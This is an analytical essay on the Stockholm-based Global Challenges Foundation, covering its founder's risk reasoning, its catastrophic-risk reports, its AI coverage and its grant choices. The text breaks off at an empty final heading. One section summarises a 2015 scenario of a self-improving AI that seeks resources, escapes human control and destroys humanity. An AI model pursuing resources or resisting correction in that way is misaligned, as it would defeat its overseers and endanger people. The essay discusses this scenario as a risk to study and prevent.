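# The Global Challenges Foundation and its work on catastrophic risk, AI and global governance

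## The founder's argument and the foundation he paid for

The Global Challenges Foundation is a non-profit organisation in Stockholm that publishes on the gravest dangers to humanity and argues for international institutions able to manage them. The Hungarian-Swedish investor László Szombatfalvy (1927–2022) funded it. People who read about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to come across the foundation through its reports. In 2015 it published Armstrong and Pamlin's *12 Risks with infinite impact*, whose executive summary lists AI with nuclear war, extreme climate change and nine other threats. Its latest risk report covers AI in military decision-making. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also has a topic page on the foundation.

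On its page *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the foundation defines a global catastrophic risk as a possible event or process that could threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. Its examples are climate change, ecosystem collapse, pandemics, weapons of mass destruction and emerging technologies such as AI. The most extreme kind is an existential risk, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity could never recover. Global governance is the mix of treaties, organisations, courts and informal rules that states and others use to handle cross-border problems without a world government. Szombatfalvy thought weak global governance was the main reason the other dangers persist.

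### The investor and his gift

Szombatfalvy came from Budapest. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he began studying law after the Second World War, switched to art because it was then the least politically sensitive subject, and became a professional illusionist. He fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against the Soviet regime. He went to business school there, took a job and bought shares on the side, so successfully that investing became his full-time work. Swedish investors knew him for his systematic method of calculating a share's risk.

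His interest in world order goes back well before the foundation. In a foreword to Szombatfalvy's book, Anders Wijkman, a former member of the European Parliament, recalls a telephone call in the early 1980s, when Wijkman headed the Swedish Red Cross. Szombatfalvy wanted to finance a feature film against nuclear weapons and for a new world order, whatever it cost. He hoped Ingmar Bergman might direct it, but the film was never made.

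In 2012 he gave SEK 500 million to create the foundation. Funnelfeedr's company listing, *Stiftelsen Global Challenges Foundation*, has 2011 as the founding year, and some accounts have March 2013. The money was meant to spread knowledge of the most pressing global risks and encourage discussion of better and fairer ways to manage them.

### Probability against damage

Szombatfalvy explained his reasons most fully in a short book, *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* (2009), published three years before the gift. It names four "mega-problems": environmental damage, climate change, organised political violence and poverty, but not AI. He admits in the preface that he is not a scientist. He reasons as an investor would about things that nobody can predict precisely.

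He starts from the insurer's formula, in which risk equals the possible damage multiplied by its probability. The formula works for a house because money can replace it. If a house would cost $1 million to rebuild and has a one-in-10,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the risk is $100 a year, which is what fire insurance should cost before the insurer adds expenses and profit.

It does not work, he argues, when the loss is beyond repair. When human lives or permanently worse living conditions are at stake, the size of the damage matters much more than the probability. In the extreme case the probability stops mattering, because infinity multiplied by a small number is still infinity. His example is a couple in a rather poor country whose daughter has a rare illness and may die without costly treatment abroad. They borrow the money and accept a much lower standard of living for five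 years. If the chance of her death were a sixth or a thirtieth as large, hardly anyone would expect them to make only a sixth or a thirtieth of the effort.

Taken literally, this rule would forbid nearly everything, because most things people do carry some tiny chance of irreparable harm. Szombatfalvy therefore excludes negligible probabilities, meaning those that people in general treat as zero. He estimates the threshold from commercial flying, where passengers board without thinking about the risk of about one crash per million flights. He doubts that they or the authorities would ever have tolerated ten times that rate, and he calls this reasoning unscientific but quite reasonable. Above the threshold, he considers any sacrifice reasonable if it is smaller than the potential damage.

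Climate change gets the longest treatment. He calculated averages from a published survey of 43 climate experts, whose results had appeared as complicated bar charts. If warming stayed below 2.7°C until 2200, the experts gave on average a 20 percent probability that all or almost all of Greenland's ice would melt, and 17 percent that at least half of the Amazon rainforest would die or burn. With warming of 4.7 to 8.7°C, the averages rose to 67 and 45 percent. Experts who expected no such event, or no danger from it, count as zero in these averages.

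He argues that even people who distrust the experts can hardly be more than 99 percent sure that the large majority of climate researchers are wrong. Multiplying the remaining one percent by the 20 percent probability for Greenland still gives a risk of one in 500, and nobody would board an aircraft at those odds.

The comparison is loose, though, because one in a million is the risk of a single flight, while the survey covers nearly two centuries. At the crash rate he uses, someone who flies 500 times in a lifetime has a total risk of about one in 2,000. One in 500 is still higher, so his conclusion holds, but the margin is much smaller than the thousandfold gap he claims between climate catastrophe and car accidents.

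Treating a loss as infinite causes more trouble, because a one-in-ten chance of it then counts the same as a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and the formula cannot be used to decide which danger to tackle first. Szombatfalvy sees that this cannot be right. He insists that cutting a large risk to a smaller one is worth great sacrifices, and he thinks the parents would have borrowed the money for that too. But he gives no way to compare one irreparable loss with another, which a foundation with a limited budget needs. The foundation's work still took up the idea of unlimited loss. In the acknowledgements to their report on "infinite" impacts, Armstrong and Pamlin thank him first and describe his work as the report's basis.

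### Why governments neglect unlikely disasters

Szombatfalvy blames much of the neglect on missing risk assessments. He complains that researchers describe terrible outcomes without publishing estimates of how likely they are. Voters then cannot tell a real threat from a far-fetched one, and politicians who might take unpopular measures lack public support. Politicians are also reluctant to admit to a danger that only such measures could remove. Experts may tone down their warnings for fear of paralysing people.

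People also deceive themselves, firmly believing that terrible things cannot happen to them or their children. Good luck strengthens this belief, and Szombatfalvy thinks six decades without a nuclear attack have lulled the public. He retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a computer indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov judged that the United States would not start a war with only five, and against his instructions he did not pass on the alarm. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. The public learned of the incident in 1998.

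*Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss*, an opinion piece that the University of Cambridge published in 2019, makes a similar diagnosis. It says that it is hard to mobilise a response to improbable disasters, that no sharp lesson has yet taught governments to prepare, and that many of these risks develop over decades while politicians work to shorter timetables. It also blames governments' incentives and skills, which is a reason to doubt Szombatfalvy's main remedy, a better-informed public. His own evidence is another reason, because the expert survey he relies on was already public, and he remarks that it got less attention than it deserved.

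He names population growth as another root cause, and denies that women have a human right to more than two children. In 2015 the foundation's description of itself linked the great threats to rapid population growth, but its current mission statement does not mention the subject.

### States that cannot decide together

The book's central political argument has four steps: only global action can solve global problems; global action requires global decisions; only a supranational body, with authority over states, can make those decisions; and no effective body of that kind exists.

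States rely instead on voluntary agreements, and Szombatfalvy finds three faults in them. Negotiations drag on while the problem grows, each government bargains for its national interest, and nobody can punish a state that breaks its word. International law also treats deforestation and carbon emissions as internal matters, although everyone bears the consequences. He argues that a company that spends money to protect the environment loses ground to competitors that do not, so governments have to impose the cost on all companies, and equally in all countries. Disarmament fails for a related reason. A nuclear power that distrusts American intentions will keep its warheads, because without them it could not stand up to the world's strongest conventional army.

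The third step is the weak one, and the book itself contains a counterexample. When researchers traced the damage to the ozone layer to industrial chlorine, most countries passed laws against its release, although no supranational body forced them to. Szombatfalvy attributes this to the danger being imminent and the remedy relatively cheap. That seems right, but it narrows his claim to dangers that are expensive to remove, or whose removal would make some states lose an advantage over others.

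With that limit, the argument is strong, and it does not depend on the disputed percentages. It requires only that some disasters would be irreversible, that their probability is well above what anyone would accept from an airline, and that no state can lower it alone. Leaving such dangers to voluntary bargaining therefore means betting humanity's future on luck. People in risky businesses who want to survive, he writes, never gamble more than they can afford to lose. The same reasoning applies to any disaster that meets these conditions, so the foundation could later add AI to its list.

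He proposes instead a neutral assembly for global questions, with rules so "watertight" that no group of states could turn it to its own advantage. International courts would settle disputes between nations. He denies that this amounts to a United States of the world, and he would not require member states to be democracies, since that would rule out negotiating with China from the start. Yet he also wants a supranational police force to replace all national armed forces, which goes far beyond most of what people now discuss as global governance.

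Szombatfalvy accepts much of the objection that states will not give up power, least of all the power to defend themselves. He lists nationalism, mutual suspicion, resistance to any "supreme authority" and the low standing of the United Nations as real obstacles. On whether humanity will manage the change in the foreseeable future, he writes, "I do not know, but I do know it is necessary." He answers that every state has an interest in the change, because a healthy country cannot stay healthy for long in a sick world, and that people have extended their loyalty before, from family to tribe to region to nation. He thinks the greatest obstacle is that nobody has yet produced a detailed design. If no design can rule out abuse, he argues, people should compare the dangers of the best one with those of full sovereignty and switch only if the new system is obviously safer. Meanwhile, he thinks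 governments should keep negotiating under the present rules.

This is a good argument that states ought to share power, but a poor explanation of why they would. Governments that put national interest first in climate talks would have to set it aside to create the assembly, and creating it is the kind of global decision he says they cannot make. He thinks this could change, at least for climate, if the public, perhaps especially the young, understood the risks and forced leaders to change course, or if a catastrophe were bad enough to make everyone recognize the danger. The foundation has worked on the first of these by informing people about risk. In 2016 it also launched an international competition, the New Shape Prize, to find the missing design.

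### The foundation today

In 2015 the foundation wrote that the great problems ["appear insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate"](S9). According to its *About* page, its mission is now to "facilitate the changes needed in global governance to mitigate global catastrophic risks". The newer wording would allow for Szombatfalvy's assembly or for much smaller reforms. The foundation works through partners, raises awareness, brings researchers and policymakers together and argues for reform. It supports only activities without political or religious affiliation.

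The Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* page lists a staff of seven, one of them on parental leave. The foundation has posts for climate and sustainability and for common security, but none specifically for AI. Anja Olin Pape has been executive director since 1 July 2026, after six years at the foundation, most recently as head of programmes. In the press release on her appointment, she describes the task as building stronger cooperation, common rules and institutions for risks that no country can manage alone. The foundation counts AI among those risks, along with climate change, biodiversity collapse and nuclear weapons.

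Five of the board's seven members still come from the founder's old world of finance and business journalism. Four of those five have worked for the Swedish business magazine *Affärsvärlden*, which the chairman, Jan Andersson, once edited. Mats Andersson ran one of Sweden's national pension funds, and Magnus Angenfelt, a hedge fund manager, profiled Szombatfalvy in a book on the world's best investors. The other two members are a labour lawyer and Anna Lindstedt, a diplomat who helped negotiate the Paris Agreement on climate. The advisers bring more knowledge of the risks themselves. They include the climate scientist Johan Rockström and Richard Gowan, who follows the United Nations for the International Crisis Group. None of the published biographies of staff, board or advisers mentions work on AI.

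It is less clear how much the foundation can spend, because a search turned up no annual accounts and so no figures for its current assets or yearly grants.

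## Which danger from AI: loss of control or military use

Szombatfalvy left AI out of his four "mega-problems" in 2009. In 2015 his foundation published a report that gave AI the highest upper estimate of any danger, a chance of up to 10 percent of ending civilisation for good within a century. The main worry then was loss of control, in which capable AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The AI chapter in the foundation's 2026 report is mainly about military use, above all software that advises commanders in war. Which danger the foundation puts first matters because the two lead to different remedies.

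### How AI came onto the list

In 2015, Armstrong and Pamlin set out to list the risks with an "infinite" impact, meaning that civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or that all human life ends. They think none of their risks is likely to do this directly, so they also define an infinite threshold, which is damage great enough that it could set off a chain of events with that result. Their example for a pandemic is a disease that kills two billion people or more.

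They searched the academic literature for risks whose estimated impact might be infinite and compared the result with the priorities of leading organisations. They dropped dangers that are too small, such as tsunamis, and those nobody can do anything about, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst. They also dropped population growth, which Szombatfalvy had called a root cause, because they saw it as part of the climate and ecosystem risks. In January 2014 they discussed the list at two workshops, with risk experts in Oxford and financial experts in London. The participants removed nothing and added one item, a collapse of the global economic and political system. The list shows which dangers researchers have taken seriously, but this method can include a speculative danger as easily as a well-measured one.

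Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the part on AI. He starts with a machine that has roughly human skills. Its owners could train it in a profession and copy it at will, and it would gain from every increase in computer speed. If it became good at computer research, it could improve its own design repeatedly, and its intelligence might grow very quickly. Neither its makers nor an international regulator could easily control such a system. It would probably try to get more intelligence and resources, because both are useful for almost any goal. Unless its goals spelled out the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, it would end up building a world without people.

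Armstrong thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. He reasons that an AI that expected to lose a fight with humanity would not start one and would remain a working part of society, while one powerful enough to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. He adds that an AI this powerful, if built safely, could help against most of the other risks on the list.

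Armstrong writes that there may be no intelligence explosion if each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder. The world would then have many AI systems of different abilities, and the dangers would be economic disruption and AI-enabled warfare. The 2015 report therefore already included military use, mostly as a danger that remains if its main scenario is wrong.

Armstrong and Pamlin give these probabilities for the next 100 years, or 200 years in the case of climate change:

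| Risk | Reaching the infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate |
| Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
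| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate |

AI is the only risk given the same probability of reaching the threshold as of having an infinite impact. A pandemic is 50,000 times as likely to reach the threshold as to have an infinite impact, mainly because it would leave infrastructure and ecosystems intact. Armstrong and Pamlin think an AI system capable of causing a disaster that reaches the threshold would probably also be capable of causing an infinite impact.

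The estimated probabilities of infinite impact for the eight other risks that have such an estimate add up to about 0.135 percent. If the true probability for AI is higher than that, AI is a greater threat to humanity's survival than those eight risks combined.

Armstrong and Pamlin warn against relying on these numbers. The asteroid figures are calculated from good data, while those for AI are guesses by a small group, many of them with "a passion for AI". In 2015, nobody could describe a working AI of the relevant kind or simulate even a simple version. Capable AI systems now exist and researchers can test them. But the range given for AI begins at zero, so it reflects a lack of knowledge more than it estimates the risk.

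Szombatfalvy's argument about climate still gives some reason to take the guess seriously. If someone gives the AI enthusiasts' top figure of 10 percent only a one percent chance of being right, that leaves a risk of one in 1,000, twenty times the figure for an infinite impact from nuclear war. The argument is weaker here than for climate change, where he could cite the large majority of researchers in the field.

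### The comparison with car crashes

The next report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), set a much lower bar for what counted as a global catastrophe. The foundation published it with the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. According to Gizmodo's summary, the report defined a global catastrophic risk as an event that would kill about a tenth of the world's people or do comparable harm, and it considered what might happen within five years. It named nuclear war and pandemics, both natural and engineered, as the pressing threats. It listed AI among the less likely ones, along with catastrophic climate change and a geoengineering disaster.

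AI could rank lower here without anyone having refuted Armstrong's scenario. His case depends on how complete the destruction would be and on what could happen over a century. Neither matters much in an assessment of what might kill a tenth of humanity by 2021.

The report became known for a different claim, that human extinction was more than five times likelier than a car crash to kill the average person. Geier's (2016) *Fortune* article, *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, repeated the claim and credited it to a "Global Challenges Forum". Geier wrote that an American's chance of dying in a crash is one in 9,395 in any year and about one in 120 over a lifetime.

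The other figure in the comparison was a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance of extinction is about 9.5 percent. A risk of 0.1 percent a year is about nine times the annual risk of dying in a crash, so "more than five times" is, if anything, an understatement.

The arithmetic is right, but the 0.1 percent was an assumption, not an estimate. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced it to the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. Stern had assumed the figure when modelling how much weight to give future generations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote in the text of their report that Stern had "suggested" it, but a full-page quotation in the same report called it an "estimate". *The Atlantic* built an article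 around the comparison. HughPickens.com summarised that article for the technology site Slashdot in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, and presented the figure as the foundation's own estimate of the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war.

A critic on Tumblr spotted the mistake. The Global Priorities Project accepted the criticism, published an erratum and got *The Atlantic* to correct its article. Sandman noticed that the correction introduced a new error by giving the assumed chance as .01, which was ten times too high.

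Sandman thinks the report's main point still holds. People take precautions against car crashes although any one driver is unlikely to die in one, so they should take precautions against unlikely catastrophes too. That is fair, but the argument doesn't need the 9.5 percent figure, which was what made the comparison startling. The figure also fits badly with the table the foundation had published a year earlier, in 2015. There, the eight risks other than AI added up to 0.135 percent over a century, about a seventieth of 9.5 percent. Of the risks given a figure, only AI could make up the difference, and only near the top of its range.

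### From AI in general to AI in the chain of command

Later editions continued to cover AI. According to PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), that year's report ended with articles by three scientists, including one on the study of AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) had a chapter called "Artificial intelligence", and its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) also had a chapter on AI.

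*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, by Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), which the foundation published on 15 December 2025, covers "AI in military decision-making" as one of five risks, alongside climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction and near-Earth asteroids. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the AI chapter. A photo caption in the chapter's web version describes her as an adviser to the foundation.

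Garcia writes mostly about decision support systems, military software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to a commander. Unlike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, these systems leave the order to a person. Garcia argues that this person may still have less and less influence on what happens.

One reason is that an army can act faster if it can process information faster, so its adversaries have to speed up or fall behind. This competition makes it unlikely that leaders will use the time saved by quick analysis to think. Garcia warns that in a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation.

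When rushed, commanders may also accept a machine's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. They often cannot check its reasoning, because the inner workings of many machine-learning systems are opaque. If the recommendation is wrong and civilians die, it is hard to say who is responsible. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, presumes that a human foresaw the consequences and made a choice.

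The recommendations themselves may be unreliable in battle, even if the system did well in testing. Ordinary software follows explicit rules, but a system trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations its training data did not cover. A system trained on data from one region or type of conflict may do badly in another. Adversaries can also deliberately feed it misleading data.

Garcia considers nuclear command the gravest case. AI in early-warning systems could raise more false alarms and would give hackers new ways to break in. It could also weaken deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack. A state that expects AI to help its enemy find and destroy its missiles loses that confidence and has a reason to fire early.

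Stanislav Petrov's decision not to pass on the false alarm of 1983 fits Garcia's argument well, though she does not discuss him. He had enough time to think, was willing to distrust the warning system, and could weigh American intentions, which were not in its data. An officer with less time and a system that had nearly always been right would have been more likely to pass on the alarm.

This case for putting military use first needs far fewer assumptions than Armstrong's, because it does not require an intelligence explosion or an AI with goals of its own. The weapons exist, and armed forces already use decision support systems in their missions. But Garcia gives no estimate of how much AI raises the chance of war and describes no crisis that it made worse. She also accepts that AI may bring benefits, such as fewer casualties.

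### What governments have agreed so far

Garcia describes three diplomatic efforts, none of which has produced a binding rule. The oldest is the Geneva talks on an autonomous weapons treaty, where a UN group of governmental experts has met periodically since 2017. All the major military powers take part, but the group decides by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. Governments still disagree about what counts as meaningful human control over a weapon and how humanitarian law applies to decision support systems. They could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough, but the major powers might then ignore the result. Szombatfalvy described this difficulty: a rule may never be agreed if every state must accept it, but may not help much without the strongest states.

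Smaller and middle-sized states have led a separate series of meetings on responsible military AI, with summits in 2023 and 2024 that produced voluntary principles. More than 50 states have also endorsed a political declaration on the same subject. States face no penalty for violating the principles or the declaration.

The remaining effort consists of General Assembly resolutions. Garcia reports 164 votes for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which she dates to December 2023, and 165 votes to two for a resolution on AI in the military domain on 6 November 2024. Both tallies come from the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. The full Assembly adopted the first resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions, and the second in December 2024. The majorities were large at both stages, so the error does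 not weaken her argument that most states want rules. But such resolutions are not binding, so support from 150 states without advanced military AI does little to restrain the few that have it.

### Which danger is greater

The 2015 figures allow a rough comparison. If AI in command systems doubled the risk of nuclear war, an invented but large effect, the chance of reaching the infinite threshold would rise from 5 to 10 percent. That increase of 5 percentage points equals the midpoint of the range for AI itself, so military use could matter about as much as loss of control to someone who wants to prevent the deaths of billions. However, the chance of an infinite impact would rise only from 0.005 to 0.01 percent. Loss of control would be the greater danger on that measure if its probability were above 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000.

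The answer therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose everything than to lose a large part of humanity. Szombatfalvy's rule about unlimited losses favours giving loss of control at least equal attention. The foundation's current definition of a global catastrophic risk requires only a threat to a large part of humanity, which is easier to reconcile with Garcia's choice. Anyone who thinks the probability of loss of control is practically zero will also agree with Garcia, and the 2015 range includes probabilities that low.

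The remedies can conflict as well. Garcia wants states to be more open about their military AI, because secrecy leads each side to assume the worst. Armstrong and Pamlin describe a 2013 model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can cut safety precautions to get ahead. In the model, the outcome is safer when there are fewer teams, when there is less enmity between them, and when they do not know how far the others have got. Openness might therefore reduce suspicion between armies but make a race between developers more dangerous. Armstrong also thought that military AI might have more safeguards than other designs, while Garcia expects competition to push it into service before anyone has tested it enough.

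Other experts have given Garcia's choice some support. A 2026 horizon scan in the journal *One Earth* ranked AI in nuclear weapons systems first. A *Lancet* commission, however, includes malicious AI, which a chapter on military decision-making does not cover. Expert attention to nuclear command is a good reason to include Garcia's chapter, but it does not justify making it the only one.

The foundation's 2026 report has a chapter on asteroids but none on loss of control, although the foundation's definition page still lists AI in general among its examples. Including asteroids makes the omission harder to defend, because the foundation's 2015 report put the chance of an infinite impact from an asteroid at 0.00013 percent, with better data than for any other risk.

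The foundation does not explain the choice either. Its strategic adviser, Jens Orback, speaks for it in the report's foreword, *Forward*. He presents the five subjects as the most threatening global catastrophic risks and calls a binding agreement on autonomous weapons both urgent and difficult, but he gives no reason for limiting AI to its military use. A plausible reason is that military AI suits the foundation's argument about institutions, since states create the rivalry between armies and could settle it by treaty. Armstrong was much less sure that governments could help with loss of control. He thought effective regulation would be very difficult before anyone knew what form AI would take, and that if the first group to build it gained a decisive lead, that group's decisions would matter more than relations between states.

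## Whom to support: risk researchers or reformers of institutions

The Global Challenges Foundation produced its first risk reports with existential risk researchers. In November 2026, its *Initiatives* page listed 28 current partners, none of them a centre for existential risk or AI safety. Most worked on international law, the United Nations, peace or the climate. Szombatfalvy had complained both that nobody published proper risk assessments and that no institution could act on them. Funding researchers addresses the first complaint and funding reformers addresses the second, so his argument does not settle which to fund.

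### The early ties

According to the full version of the 2015 report, *Global Challenges*, Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks under the direction of Dennis Pamlin, the foundation's project manager, who wrote and edited the rest. Nick Bostrom, the founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had suggested the collaboration, and FHI hosted one of the two workshops. Seth Baum, who runs a small American think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), helped develop the method for choosing the risks. Answering questions on the EA Forum, Baum (2015) described this as "a small amount of content". In *February Newsletter*, Baum (2015) also credits a GCRI colleague, Robert de Neufville, and mentions no payment.

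It is unclear whether the foundation paid FHI for Armstrong's time. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) attributes 60 percent of the institute's funding up to 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. The breakdown does not name the foundation, so any payment was either too small to list or part of the private donations, which came to about £760,000.

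The 2016 report was a joint publication. Four of its five authors, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, belonged to the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the fifth worked at FHI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues announced that they had released the report "with the Global Challenges Foundation". That wording does not show whether the foundation had commissioned it.

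Only one grant to existential-risk researchers has a known sum, and it was small. According to *Five GCR grants from the Global Challenges Foundation*, a post on the EA Forum, the foundation paid €10,000 for each of five research overviews. Two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote one of them. They reviewed international rules for eight dangers and found clusters of regulation for nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but mostly gaps for catastrophic uses of AI. They suggested exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would quickly step up efforts when early signs of a catastrophe appeared. The post's author rarely heard about the foundation and did not know the writers of the other four overviews, so the foundation was already somewhat distant from the effective altruism movement.

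### What became of the researchers

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring. Its largest team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023, the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Project published another report in 2017, after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. It is unclear how the project ended.

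The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) was still operating at the end of 2024, but barely. Until 2018 it had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year, according to its *2018 Annual Report*. Its known backers were mostly wealthy individuals. In *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support*, Baum thanks the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the total from that fund at nearly $450,000 by June 2022. GCRI had five team members at its peak, but by the time of its *2024 Annual Report*, Baum was the only one left in the core team and had considered closing the institute.

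These histories explain why the old partners are missing from the foundation's list, but not why nobody has replaced them. The Cambridge centre and the Centre for the Governance of AI would have been obvious candidates.

### The partners now

Of the partners, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, does the work closest to the subject of Garcia's chapter on military AI. The list of partners also includes the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies military AI among other subjects, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and the office of the UN Secretary-General. The list doesn't include the amount or purpose of the support, so it is impossible to tell how much goes to work on AI.

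The link with SIPRI seems to be recent. SIPRI's list of donors for 2023 does not include the foundation, though it lists gifts as small as SEK 19,075. In February 2026 the foundation wrote that it had spent two years strengthening its work on "common security", which would fit a start in 2024 or later.

The foundation still funds research into dangers, but that research concerns the state of the planet. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) calls the foundation a key supporter that funds the commission's work on "Safe and Just Boundaries", the limits within which the Earth should remain stable and people should be able to live decently. Johan Rockström, who co-chairs the commission, sat on the foundation's board until February 2025, when he became its senior adviser, according to a press release by the Global Challenges Foundation (2025).

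Another partner, the Stockholm School of Economics, has a Global Challenges programme, and the school's *Global Challenges Advisory Board* lists Rockström as chair. Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, reports that the partnership added teaching on global risks. These links suggest that the foundation's research money goes to institutions where it has long had an expert of its own. They are not evidence of bad grants, and Rockström is a leading scientist in the field.

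### The nuclear consortium

The foundation does work with funders of AI safety, but on nuclear risk. In January 2026 it joined the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. The other members are Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. At the launch, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the consortium would distribute the money over two years, probably in grants of at least $500,000.

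According to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, Carnegie coordinates the consortium, but each funder reviews the applications itself and decides what to support. A proposal that several members back can also receive matching money.

Nearly 500 applicants answered the first call, and 12 succeeded, about one in 40. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists awards worth $5.44 million:

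| Recipient | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Deterrence and managing escalation | $680,000 |
| New America | Restoring deterrence after it fails | $650,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Verifying the Outer Space Treaty | $600,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modelling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 |
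| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear programme from open sources | $473,500 |
| Search for Common Ground | Modelling ways to reduce nuclear dangers | $450,000 |
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $440,000 |
| Perry World House | Building confidence between the US and China | $385,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Preventing Russian opportunism during a second crisis | $317,500 |
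| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Modelling nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | A strategic agenda for China and the West | $190,000 |

None of this money came from the foundation, because it joined only after the round. The projects include both research and diplomacy, and none of their titles mentions AI.

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) argues that promising nuclear projects need more than one funder can provide, so pooling allows larger grants. The awards offer little support for this. Nine of the twelve were below $500,000, and Carnegie Corporation of New York alone supported the $450,000 project. Founders Pledge's own fund gave $400,000 to a separate study of how to end a nuclear war. A better reason for a foundation with seven staff to join is that it can see hundreds of proposals and compare its judgement with that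 of more experienced funders, such as Carnegie, which has made more than 600 nuclear security grants worth over $160 million in four decades.

The foundation's own reasons are broader. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) presents joining as part of the foundation's work for a peace "anchored in law, not strength", and includes military uses of AI among the dangers this work should reduce. The second call, the first with the foundation as a funder, is broad enough to include such work. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) required projects to address at least one of three areas: escalation and crises that spread across several domains of warfare; verification and monitoring; and governance, institutions and expert training. Grants range from $50,000 to $1 million, and the members expected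 to announce their decisions in late autumn or winter 2026.

Founders Pledge has shown that the same kind of funder can support diplomacy on AI beyond its military uses. Seven of its fund's ten grants in 2025 were mainly about AI, and made up about $990,000 of the $1.68 million it gave. One pays for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on advanced AI, including the risks from AI agents. Another supports planning for talks on superintelligence.

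### The case for research

The Global Challenges Foundation states on its *Library* page that new models of global governance require better knowledge of the risks. An institution that does not know which dangers are serious, or how to reduce them, may use its powers badly.

A more practical argument is that a little private money with no conditions attached can make a large difference in a field that struggles to attract academic funding. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a clear disciplinary home and a record of results, and FHI had none of these when it started. Besides its director, it had three salaried researchers, who sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills.

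That argument was much stronger in 2012 than it is now. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute notes that leading AI labs, government agencies and nonprofits now work on topics that once barely survived in a single philosophy department. Research that compares risks is still short of money because most funders focus on one risk. GCRI blames this for part of its trouble. The foundation publishes reports on risks ranging from asteroids to AI, so it is one of the few funders with an obvious interest in comparing them.

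It is less certain how much the work would achieve. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum thought it worth trying but did not yet know whether more of it would be worthwhile. He had helped produce a detailed study of the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and its estimates of the risk in a single year still ranged over several orders of magnitude. Similarly detailed work on AI may therefore do little to narrow the 2015 report's range of 0 to 10 percent.

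### The case for reform

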